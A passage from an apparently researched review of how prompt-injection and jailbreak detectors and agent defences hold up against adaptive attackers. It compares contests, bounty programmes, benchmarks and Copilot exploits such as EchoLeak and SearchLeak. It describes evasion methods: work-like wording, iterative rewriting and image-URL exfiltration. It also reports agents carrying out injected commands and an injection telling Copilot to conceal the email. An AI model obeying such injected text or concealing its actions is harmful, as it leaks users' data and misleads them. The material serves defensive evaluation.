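Prompt Shields did worst on every measure except false alarms, where it did best. The organisers aimed to keep each detector's false alarm rate under 5%. On the Enron emails, Prompt Shields raised no false alarms, while the judge's rate was right at the limit. Prompt Shields might have caught more attacks with a lower threshold, but its customers cannot set one.

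The team figures are also imprecise. A rate of 31.8% would be consistent with 7 teams out of 22, and with so few teams, the differences between defences with similar rates may be partly due to chance. The average number of attempts includes only teams that eventually succeeded, and a few teams that made very many attempts inflate it. For Prompt Shields, the average was 89 attempts, with a standard deviation of 426.

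For the second phase, the organisers updated Prompt Shields, gave TaskTracker newer models, revised the judge's prompt and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody beat the full combination of defences on GPT-4o mini. A screenshot of the leaderboard shows 6 solves with GPT-4o mini and 23 with Phi-3 against the updated Prompt Shields alone on the first level. Because the organisers made all the changes at once, the results cannot show which one helped most.

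The attackers had improved too. The updated Prompt Shields caught 67.8% of the first-phase attacks but only 48.7% of the second-phase ones, while the original version caught 60.4% and 42.5%. The update therefore raised the detection rate by six or seven percentage points, but both versions' rates were 18 or 19 points lower on the second-phase attacks. TaskTracker, which reads the model's internal state, caught a larger share of the new attacks than of the old ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues, like Zarfati, attribute the weakness of text classifiers to attacks that read like ordinary work email.

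### More access, more tries

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, gave the attacker far more access. They first tested two detectors against known attacks on two collections of tasks. Meta's first Prompt Guard caught every attack but flagged 89% and 84% of the clean texts in the two collections. Attention Tracker, which checks whether the model's attention shifts from the user's instruction to an injected one, flagged no clean texts and caught every attack in one collection and 31% in the other.

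Jia and colleagues then attacked Attention Tracker adaptively, with full access to its workings. Its detection rate fell from 100% to 4% on the first collection and from 31% to zero on the second. Every text that evaded detection also made the model carry out the injected task, so the attacker did not have to make the injection less effective to hide it. The adaptive test used only 50 and 25 cases, and the model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters. An outsider attacking a hosted service would not have full access to the detector's workings, and Jia and colleagues did not test any commercial detection service.

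*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack method that needed no access to the internals of the detector or the agent. A language model rewrote each attack up to 800 times, and after each try it received the detector's verdict and confidence score, along with the agent's response. The test used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The results below show how often the whole attack worked, not how often the detector missed it.

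| Detector | Known attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median tries when successful, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
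| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. This is consistent with PIGuard's many false alarms on fixed tests. Prompt Guard 2 barely interfered with the agent's ordinary tasks but stopped few attacks. The test did not include Prompt Shields.

The known attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector, so the model would have looked perfectly safe in a fixed test. The adaptive attack worked on it 75% of the time. The rate was 81% with ProtectAI, but the searches varied a good deal from run to run, and Nasr and colleagues left out some tasks for that detector, so the higher rate does not mean that the detector made the model more vulnerable.

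The study also included a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and the best individual succeeded in 75%.

The contest's success rates per submission are weak evidence of how well the detectors work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded when Prompt Guard 2 was in place and 9.3% when it was not. Since a detector that blocks text shouldn't make attacks easier, the difference probably reflects who took part and how much they had practised.

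*Beyond Pattern Matching* cites a similar finding from a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight published defences against indirect injection more than half the time.

### Jailbreak detectors under attack

The most heavily tested jailbreak detectors belong to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of them. One classifier checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it midway. Both are trained on examples that a language model generates from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In the main test, the forbidden topics were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

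Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that would extract detailed answers to ten set questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product.

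A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked over 95% of a set of machine-generated attacks involving questions about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, the paid testers never attacked this version. Anthropic then opened a public demo, which The Decoder (2025) reported would run from 3 to 10 February. According to an unofficial summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people made over 300,000 attempts, and the system withstood them for five days. Four people eventually passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

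*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness of such systems partly to checking questions and answers separately, which let attackers make each look harmless on its own. The successor therefore uses an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. To save money, the system screens every exchange with a probe on the model's internal state and passes only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier.

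Anthropic had people attack four versions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
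| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered. The refusal rate is low enough for everyday use. The false refusal rate is no higher and may be lower, since some refused requests may have been real attacks.

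The improvement in robustness is less certain. The final version faced 198,000 attempts, fewer than a third as many as the first. At the first version's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

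Jailbreakers face a trade-off like the one in the email contest, because disguising a question to evade a detector can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3% when they posed the questions through two kinds of disguise that could evade the older classifiers. A user who gets past the detector this way may not know enough to notice the errors. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the large difference between the two disguises suggests attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

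### Whether the gap is real

The tests define a successful attack differently, which explains much of why jailbreak detectors seem to withstand determined attackers far better than injection detectors in these figures. Attackers in the email contest needed to trigger only one unauthorised message, while Anthropic's testers needed one method that worked on every question. Willison was disappointed by that goal because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. The prototype failed by the email contest's standard, because at least four reports got past it on each of the ten questions at the half-detail mark.

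Sharma and colleagues use the stricter standard because a novice trying to make a weapon needs good answers at many steps in a row. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester. If ten steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers is about 0.6%. They also think many answers counted as successes were less useful than their scores suggest, because testers had learned to get high marks from the automatic grader with long or tangential text. A single email with a password-reset link can harm the victim without a series of steps. The two standards partly reflect this difference in how the attacks do harm, but they make the success rates impossible to compare.

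The detectors also differ in size and scope. Anthropic fine-tuned its prototype classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a full-sized language model, while Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier. The language-model judge also outlasted the text classifier in the email contest, so some of Anthropic's advantage may come from size. Anthropic's classifiers also guard against a short list of topics, whereas an injection detector has to recognise any command an attacker might insert.

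Anthropic's classifiers can also check the model's answer, which section 3 suggested would help more against jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of their testers' prompts to measure what each part contributed. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

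Output checks can also work when the forbidden content is a known secret. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds to make other models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each response before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter has much less to look for in an email that Bob might have wanted to send.

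Jailbreak defences don't generally hold up either. Nasr and colleagues beat RPO in 98% of cases and Circuit Breakers in 100%. Neither is a separate detector, since RPO adds a protective prompt and Circuit Breakers retrains the model. None of these experiments settles whether injections are harder to detect than jailbreaks when attackers adapt, because none gave the same attackers the same budget against detectors of similar size with the same false alarm rate.

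### What retrying costs the attacker

Defenders can reply that a detector is worth having even if an expert can evade it. The email contest supports this, because detection stopped most of the emails that would otherwise have worked, and teams that beat the judge needed over five times as many attempts on average as teams that beat Prompt Shields. Nasr and colleagues, who are otherwise harshly critical, accept that detectors can block unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. They gave their attacker a large budget because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort that would take.

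Real attackers may also learn less from each failure. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker the detector's confidence score, but Prompt Shields returns only yes or no, and an application doesn't have to show outsiders even that. Eve may get no feedback unless the stolen link reaches her. A jailbreaker sees the model's reply but has to keep trying from an account that the provider can suspend. Anthropic's testers had more help than ordinary users would, since the programme let them see which of their answers had passed and resubmit once.

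One experiment measured how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. The defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. With Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues' program beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with that information, so secrecy helped, but not enough to rely on.

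An attacker can also practise against a detector before sending anything to a victim. Prompt Guard is free to download, and a customer of Prompt Shields can submit drafts and read the verdicts. What attackers learn on one target also helps them on the next. Teams that beat Prompt Shields needed an average of 157 attempts on the first level of the email contest but about 50 on each of the others. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest emails, without further tuning, on models that had not been in the contest, the attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 22.8% on GPT-5.

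How much it helps to force an attacker to make more attempts therefore depends on how many people she can reach with one success. If Eve wants only Bob's password and each failed email risks alerting him, a detector that forces her to make 89 attempts may be enough. If she can perfect an email in private and send it to 10,000 inboxes, she has to make those attempts only once. The defender's best chance is then to spot the email early and block its variants everywhere, as the contest organisers did between phases.

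## Tests of whole applications in which detection is one layer

An injected email that gets past the detector has not yet done any harm. The model still has to follow the instruction, and the application has to let the resulting action through. For a single attempt,

P(attack succeeds) = P(detector misses it) × P(model obeys, given a miss) × P(nothing blocks the action, given that the model obeys).

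In a hypothetical example, a detector misses 40% of Eve's emails, the model follows the instructions in 30% of those, and permissions block half of the resulting actions. Her attacks then succeed 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). With the same detector, she could succeed almost 40% of the time if the model followed her instructions more often and had no limits on its actions.

The layers have to be tested together, because multiplying figures from separate tests is unreliable. The emails a detector misses may be easier or harder for the model to resist than the ones it catches. In Microsoft's email contest, for instance, the emails that made the model act were also more likely to be flagged.

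Microsoft tries to design its products so that an injection does no damage even if it isn't blocked. For example, a company can label its sensitive files and stop Microsoft's Copilot assistant from summarising them. Tests of such layered applications usually report the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. Both are necessary because an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

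### Spotlighting

Spotlighting does not look for attacks. It tries to make the model less likely to obey any instruction in outside text. The application changes the text before the model reads it, and the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Hines and colleagues describe three forms:

- *Delimiting* puts a special symbol before and after the document.
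- *Datamarking* puts a symbol throughout the document, for example in place of every space, so that "the quarterly report" becomes "the^quarterly^report".
- *Encoding* converts the whole document into a code such as base-64, which represents any text with 64 letters, digits and symbols. The model has to decode the document as it works.

An attacker who knows the delimiters can copy them, so Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting in practice. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for every request. If the marker has *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker has one chance in *N*^*k* of guessing it, or about 1 in 312 million for five characters from a set of 50. For encoding, they prefer base-64 to a simple letter-swapping cipher, because an attacker could write text that such a cipher would turn into a readable command.

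The method was tested on 1,000 synthetic documents. Each contained a variation of one simple attack, which told the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. The attack counted as a success only if the keyword replaced the answer, so it failed if the model summarised the document and merely mentioned the keyword.

Without a defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised documents. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. The paper's headline result, a fall from over 50% to below 2%, therefore depends on the form of Spotlighting and on the model. Datamarking reduced the rate to below 2% on two other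 OpenAI models, including GPT-4.

Encoding also badly damaged GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on ordinary language tasks. Some of the protection may therefore have come from the model's failure to understand the documents, including the instructions inside them. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tasks, and Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for models at least as capable as GPT-4. Datamarking did not measurably harm GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on four standard tests.

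Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why Spotlighting works. They compare it to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices. Using different frequencies prevented accidental interference, but people could still imitate the tones to make free calls. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Current language models do not have one.

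### Later tests and the product

Later experiments found smaller effects, but they tested delimiters, the form that Hines and colleagues had advised against. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) put delimiters around the tool responses of a GPT-4o agent. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 57.7% to 41.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.0% to 71.7%. On τ-bench, attack success fell only from 56.1% to 52.6%, and on Agent Security Bench, another collection of agent tasks, it did not fall.

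Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, had better results with delimiters that named the source of each text. These reduced average attack success by 32.5 percentage points, from 58.2%. The researchers also added a reminder after each text not to treat its contents as commands, which may account for part of the reduction.

The two experiments did not test encoding, so they do not contradict the best results from 2024. But the 2024 attacks were less realistic, because they counted as successful only if the model abandoned its task and output a single word. A real attacker may be happy for the agent to finish the user's task as well.

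The version of Spotlighting that Microsoft offers customers uses base-64 encoding. According to documentation online in June 2026, it was still in preview and off by default. It worked only with models that developers call through Microsoft's Chat Completions interface.

Base-64 turns every three characters of plain English into four, and the encoded text usually takes more tokens than the original. Customers therefore pay for more tokens, and a long document may exceed the model's input limit. The model also sometimes mentions the encoding in its answer without being asked. Microsoft does not give an attack success rate for the product in this documentation, and the figures in the 2024 paper come from models more than three years old.

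### Cleaning tool responses

Bhagwatkar and colleagues mainly wanted to test two filters, each a language model with its own prompt. The Minimizer checks each tool call before it is sent and removes any data the user's task does not require. The Sanitizer rewrites what the tool returns, leaving out anything that looks like an injected instruction. If the Sanitizer works as intended, Bob's assistant can still use the harmless part of Eve's email.

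The table shows Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one of the suite's standard attacks. The figures for PromptArmor and CaMeL come from those methods' developers, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
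| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| AgentDojo's detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| PromptArmor | not given | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, the detector stopped most attacks but halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. On τ-bench, it stopped every attack but reduced completed tasks from 51.7% to 6.9%. These losses fit the high false alarm rates that some open detectors have on tool responses. Restricting the agent's tools stopped slightly more attacks on AgentDojo than the detector did, and the agent lost far fewer ordinary tasks. An agent without a tool for sending money cannot send any, even if the model follows an injected instruction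 to do so.

The Minimizer helped mainly when the attacker wanted private data. It also removed details that the task needed, so adding it to the Sanitizer made the agent less useful on this test, with no gain in safety. The Sanitizer's own effect on usefulness is harder to judge. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that failed in at least two of three runs with the Sanitizer but not without it. They attributed only two of these failures to the Sanitizer removing necessary information, and the other seven to the agent's own mistakes.

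### Weak benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe the Sanitizer's security as perfect on four public benchmarks, though 16.3% of attacks succeeded on Agent Security Bench. They attribute these successes to the benchmark, which counts some harmless tool calls as successful attacks. They also argue that a simple filter did this well only because the benchmarks are too easy, and they found several errors in how the benchmarks measure success.

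In some AgentDojo tasks, the injected text replaces information that the agent needs. One task asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack overwrites the items and amounts, so the agent cannot complete the task even if it ignores the injection. Another task asks the agent to send someone a summary and checks that the recipient has exactly one new message, so an agent that also sends an extra message fails. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such problems, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

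The error in Agent Security Bench was larger. The benchmark gives the agent a set of tools for each step and adds the attacker's tool even if the agent did not select it. It counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose from the full set of tools, which still included the attacker's, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. The benchmark's measure of usefulness is also weak, since an agent can get a perfect score by calling every available tool. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, does not measure task completion at all, so a filter that blocked every tool response would look ideal.

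Another weakness was that many of the attacks used fixed tags and phrases, which a language model can easily recognise. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore tried a sequence of three attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next only when the previous one had failed. They began with an existing attack, then tried seven templates that disguise the instruction as harmless background information. Finally, a language model that knew about the defence rewrote the attack up to ten times.

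| Defence | Existing attack | Added by disguised templates | Added by adaptive rewriting | Total attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

The Sanitizer still did much better than PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find injections and then deletes them. But the Sanitizer's attack success rate of zero depended on the attacks in the original test, and 12.5% of attacks succeeded before the attacker began adapting to the defence.

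### Agents that control a computer

INFUSE tests agents that work through a command line, on jobs such as fixing software and deploying systems. It has 40 tasks and 56 attacks, which the testers place in files, settings, program output and other material that the agent might read. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models without defences, in more than 26,000 runs that included an attack. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded, with rates from 3.2% to 41.9% for individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but many of its runs reached a spending limit and ended early, so the result does not show that it was the most secure.

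Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, but the model still completed 94.3% of users' tasks while under attack. It often treated the injected instruction as a necessary part of the user's task and carried out both. A user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the attack. A refusal would have warned the user more clearly, but no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

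These attack rates may be too low, because GPT-4o mini judged which attacks had succeeded and missed some that had. Three people reviewed a sample of runs and found 60 in which the agent had followed the injection. GPT-4o mini had missed 24 of these. The sample included extra cases on which AI judges had disagreed, so GPT-4o mini probably missed a smaller share overall.

Nguyen and colleagues compared defences using 20 attacks on up to ten tasks where agents had been especially vulnerable. They chose these to give the defences something to stop, so the results do not predict the defences' effect on the full benchmark. The rates below are averages over five models.

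| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---:|
| None | 58.2% |
| Strong warning in the prompt, with reminders | 14.3% |
| Labelled delimiters, with reminders | about 26% |
| Paraphrasing outside text | about 42% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

Hines and colleagues found that a warning made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Here a warning worked better than any other defence in the table, perhaps because the models were newer and the software repeated the warning after every text the agent read. The comparison is not quite even because the prompt-based and paraphrasing defences were tested on only seven tasks for four of the five models. The warning's effect on usefulness also varied widely. Task completion rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B.

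Qwen Guard and Llama Guard are classifiers for harmful chat messages. Nguyen and colleagues prompted them to check each text for attempts to override instructions or cause malicious behaviour, and replaced any flagged text. The results show that general chat filters are poor substitutes for injection detectors, but provide little evidence about services such as Prompt Shields.

Training the model itself to resist injection helped more. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained this way, reduced attack success from 29.6% to 7.8% at 70 billion parameters and from 25.8% to 11.5% at 8 billion. These tests used more tasks than those in the table, so the figures are not directly comparable.

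The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their own simple agent and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. They kept the model, task and attack the same, but only 102 of 456 attacks worked again. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because they selected only attacks that had already worked once. Still, the attack success rate that a vendor reports for a model may be a poor guide to an application built on it.

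### Using the request to explain an action

A detector that has the user's request can ask whether that request explains what the agent is about to do. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, turned this idea into a calculation. CausalArmor acts only when the agent proposes a *privileged action*, such as sending a message, writing a file or running a program. It works in four steps:

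1. A small language model estimates the probability of the proposed action, given everything the agent has read.
2. It repeats the estimate without the user's request, and again without each outside text in turn.
3. The drop in log probability measures how much the action depends on the missing part.
4. If an outside text has more influence than the user's request, another model removes the instructions from that text, and the agent chooses its action again.

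For an action *Y*, the influence of a text *X* in the context *C* is

Δ_*X*(*Y*) = log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*).

CausalArmor divides this by the number of tokens in the action, so one threshold can work for long and short actions. It flags an outside text *S* if Δ_*S* > Δ_*U* − τ, where *U* is the user's request and τ is a margin the developer sets. The default is zero, and a higher margin makes CausalArmor clean more texts.

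Suppose Bob asks his assistant for a summary, but after reading an email from Eve, it proposes sending a reset link to her server. In this invented example, the probability of that action is 0.6 with the full context, 0.5 without Bob's request and 0.001 without Eve's email. The influence of Bob's request is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, and the influence of the email is log(0.6/0.001), or about 6.4. The email is clearly responsible for the proposed action, however innocently Eve worded it.

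An email can also strongly influence an action for legitimate reasons, such as when Bob asks his assistant to reply to an address given in the email. CausalArmor may flag the reply, but the task can still succeed because the cleaning model is meant to remove instructions and keep relevant facts. The method therefore depends on that model to distinguish facts from instructions.

In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent to follow the instructions in a notice from a landlord. The notice announced a rent increase, but an attacker had added a demand for an unrelated payment, with a false claim that the agent had to make it before it could read the full document. The agent made the payment even after the demand was removed, because it had already accepted the claim in its written reasoning. When CausalArmor also erased the reasoning that followed the injection, the agent went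 back to the rent. Across their experiments, erasing the reasoning lowered average attack success from 1.75% to 0.29%.

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo and on DoomArena, which here adds attacks to the shop tasks from τ-bench. The table gives their results for Gemini 3 Pro with AgentDojo's standard attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: attack success | DoomArena: tasks completed, no attack | DoomArena: attack success |
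|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 92.8% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 88.9% |
| Repeating the user's request | 92.8% | 2.9% | 65.0% | 72.7% |
| PIGuard | 65.0% | 0.6% | 55.1% | 5.6% |
| CausalArmor | 86.6% | 0.1% | 71.0% | 3.7% |

Attacks on the undefended model succeeded about 5% of the time on AgentDojo and 89% of the time on DoomArena. The DoomArena attacker was a language model that could read the conversation and change the shop's database as it went along, including by deleting information the agent needed. Most outsiders would have less access, but the result shows that AgentDojo's fixed attacks are a poor measure of a recent model's security.

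CausalArmor stopped slightly more attacks than PIGuard on both benchmarks, and the agent completed many more ordinary tasks with CausalArmor. It was also fairly fast because it checked only privileged actions. Ordinary AgentDojo tasks took 22% to 30% longer on the three models tested, whereas DRIFT, a defence that checks every step, made them take about five to six times as long. CausalArmor still reduced task completion on AgentDojo, by about six percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and about seven for Claude Sonnet 4.

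Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the risk. If a task has *T* steps and there are *M* possible malicious actions, the chance that the agent takes one is at most

*T* × *M* × exp(−(β + γ)).

Here β measures how strongly the model favours the right action when the injected text is absent, and γ measures how far the cleaned text favours the right action over a malicious one. For ten steps and five malicious actions, a combined margin of 10 limits the risk to about 0.2%, but a margin of 5 limits it only to 34%. The formula assumes that the cleaning works, so it cannot rule out an attacker fooling the cleaning model.

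The DoomArena attacker adapted to the conversation, but Kim and colleagues do not describe it as tuning its attacks against CausalArmor. They warn that an attacker could spread an instruction over several texts so that none has much influence alone, or practise against the small model that does the scoring. CausalArmor also does nothing if Eve only wants to mislead Bob with a false summary, because the agent can give him one without taking a privileged action.

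### Fixing the plan before reading the email

A deterministic design is meant to make the attacker's wording irrelevant. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads outside text. If Bob asks his assistant to summarise Eve's latest email and send the summary to his colleague Carol, one model plans those steps and another reads the email.

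1. A planning model reads Bob's request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, gets a summary and sends it to Carol.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs the summary, a quarantined model reads the email and writes one. This model cannot call tools or change the program.
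4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. Before it calls a tool, it checks this record against the developer's policy. The policy might allow text from Eve's email to go to Carol, whom Bob named, but not to an address that appears only in the email.

Whatever Eve writes, no line of the program opens Bob's password-reset messages or contacts her server. She can still corrupt the summary that Carol receives, because the quarantined model may follow her instructions.

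In the AgentDojo table above, CaMeL has an attack success rate of zero, but its agent completed only 53.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.0% for the undefended agent. The figures come from different experiments, so the gap of 29 percentage points is only a rough estimate of how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Under attack, CaMeL's agent completed 54.5% of tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent's 50.0%. CaMeL therefore makes the agent less useful mostly when there is no attack, which is how most applications run nearly all the time.

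In tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent, and it took 2.5 times as long as their own filters on attacked banking and Slack tasks. Developers have to write policies for each kind of application. Kim and colleagues say that CaMeL cannot be used for DoomArena's conversations, in which the agent has to ask the user questions as it goes.

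The Sanitizer matched CaMeL's attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo and completed more tasks. However, attacks on the Sanitizer eventually succeeded 30% of the time, whereas rewording an attack should not help against CaMeL, because the email cannot change the plan. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not test CaMeL against the same sequence of attacks, so this advantage is inferred from its design.

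Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control, a set of established security techniques for restricting where data can go. Such systems still have to account for indirect leaks. Microsoft points out that an attacker who can observe whether an agent has called a tool can learn one bit of information from that, even if the call contains no private data.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to apply CaMeL's principle to agents with a command line. Their simplified version used the user's task to determine which commands the agent could run and what data it could send, and blocked everything else. It made no measurable difference to attack success on any of five models, and GPT-4o mini's task completion fell from 54.0% to 31.5%. The simplified version did not include CaMeL's interpreter or quarantined model, so the result does not apply to the full design.

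The attacks may explain why the simplified version had so little effect. Some were instructions to the agent to downgrade a version number or change a settings file, and many legitimate programming tasks require permission to edit the same files.

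## Records from products in use

Most experiments test defences in applications that researchers built for the purpose. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office software, is a product that companies use every day. It can read its user's email, calendar and company files, so a successful injection can do real damage. Its defences combine a detector with limits on links and images, and researchers have published several ways past them.

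### Three attacks on Copilot

The three cases in the table are researchers' demonstrations, and their accounts report no real victims.

| | EchoLeak (2025) | SearchLeak (June 2026) | Word documents (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | An email from outside the company | A link with the instruction in its search query | A document that Copilot uses as source material |
| What the user does | Asks Copilot a question | Clicks the link | Drafts or edits a document with Copilot |
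| Consequence | Confidential data goes to an outside server | Confidential data goes to an outside server | Copilot changes figures and copies the instructions into the new document |
| Safeguards that failed | Injection detector, link filter, list of approved image sites | Cleaning of Copilot's answer, list of approved image sites | A new editing feature, then a newer model |
| Was an injection detector running? | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
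| Repair | Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025 | Microsoft changed its servers | No robust repair at publication |

Aim Security found the EchoLeak vulnerability in Copilot in January 2025. Before answering a question, Copilot searches the user's email and files for relevant text. If the search returned an attacker's email, the instructions in it could make Copilot put confidential data into the web address of an image. The user's browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

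Copilot had a detector for this kind of attack. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, reports that Microsoft's XPIA classifiers missed the email because it read like instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, say that a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions would have set off the detector. This fits the prediction that ordinary wording hides injections, but a detection rate can't be calculated from one email. Ravia does not say whether Copilot's classifiers are the same as the Prompt Shields that Microsoft sells. He thinks such emails are inherently difficult, but not impossible, to detect, partly because good training data is scarce.

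The other safeguards did not depend on recognising an attack, but each had a gap. Copilot's filter removed links to outside sites from its answers but missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service fetched outside addresses on request and so passed the data on.

The researchers took about three months to reverse-engineer Copilot, according to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. In that time, they could work on each layer until they found a gap.

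Microsoft first attempted a fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and finished the fix that month. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that include stripping certain links and images from incoming text. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings. Doing so makes Copilot less useful but does not depend on detecting the attack.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. The product was real, but Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected. Goldman's article does not explain how Microsoft knew this. An email that passes the detector raises no alert, and the EchoLeak email also contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email. Microsoft could have searched the records of the service that passed on the data, but whether it did is not public.

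A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a flaw in the version of Copilot that searches a company's data. A link to the search page can include a query, and Copilot treated that query as a prompt from the user. One click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address could therefore make Copilot search the victim's mailbox and send out what it found, such as a login code in the subject line of an email.

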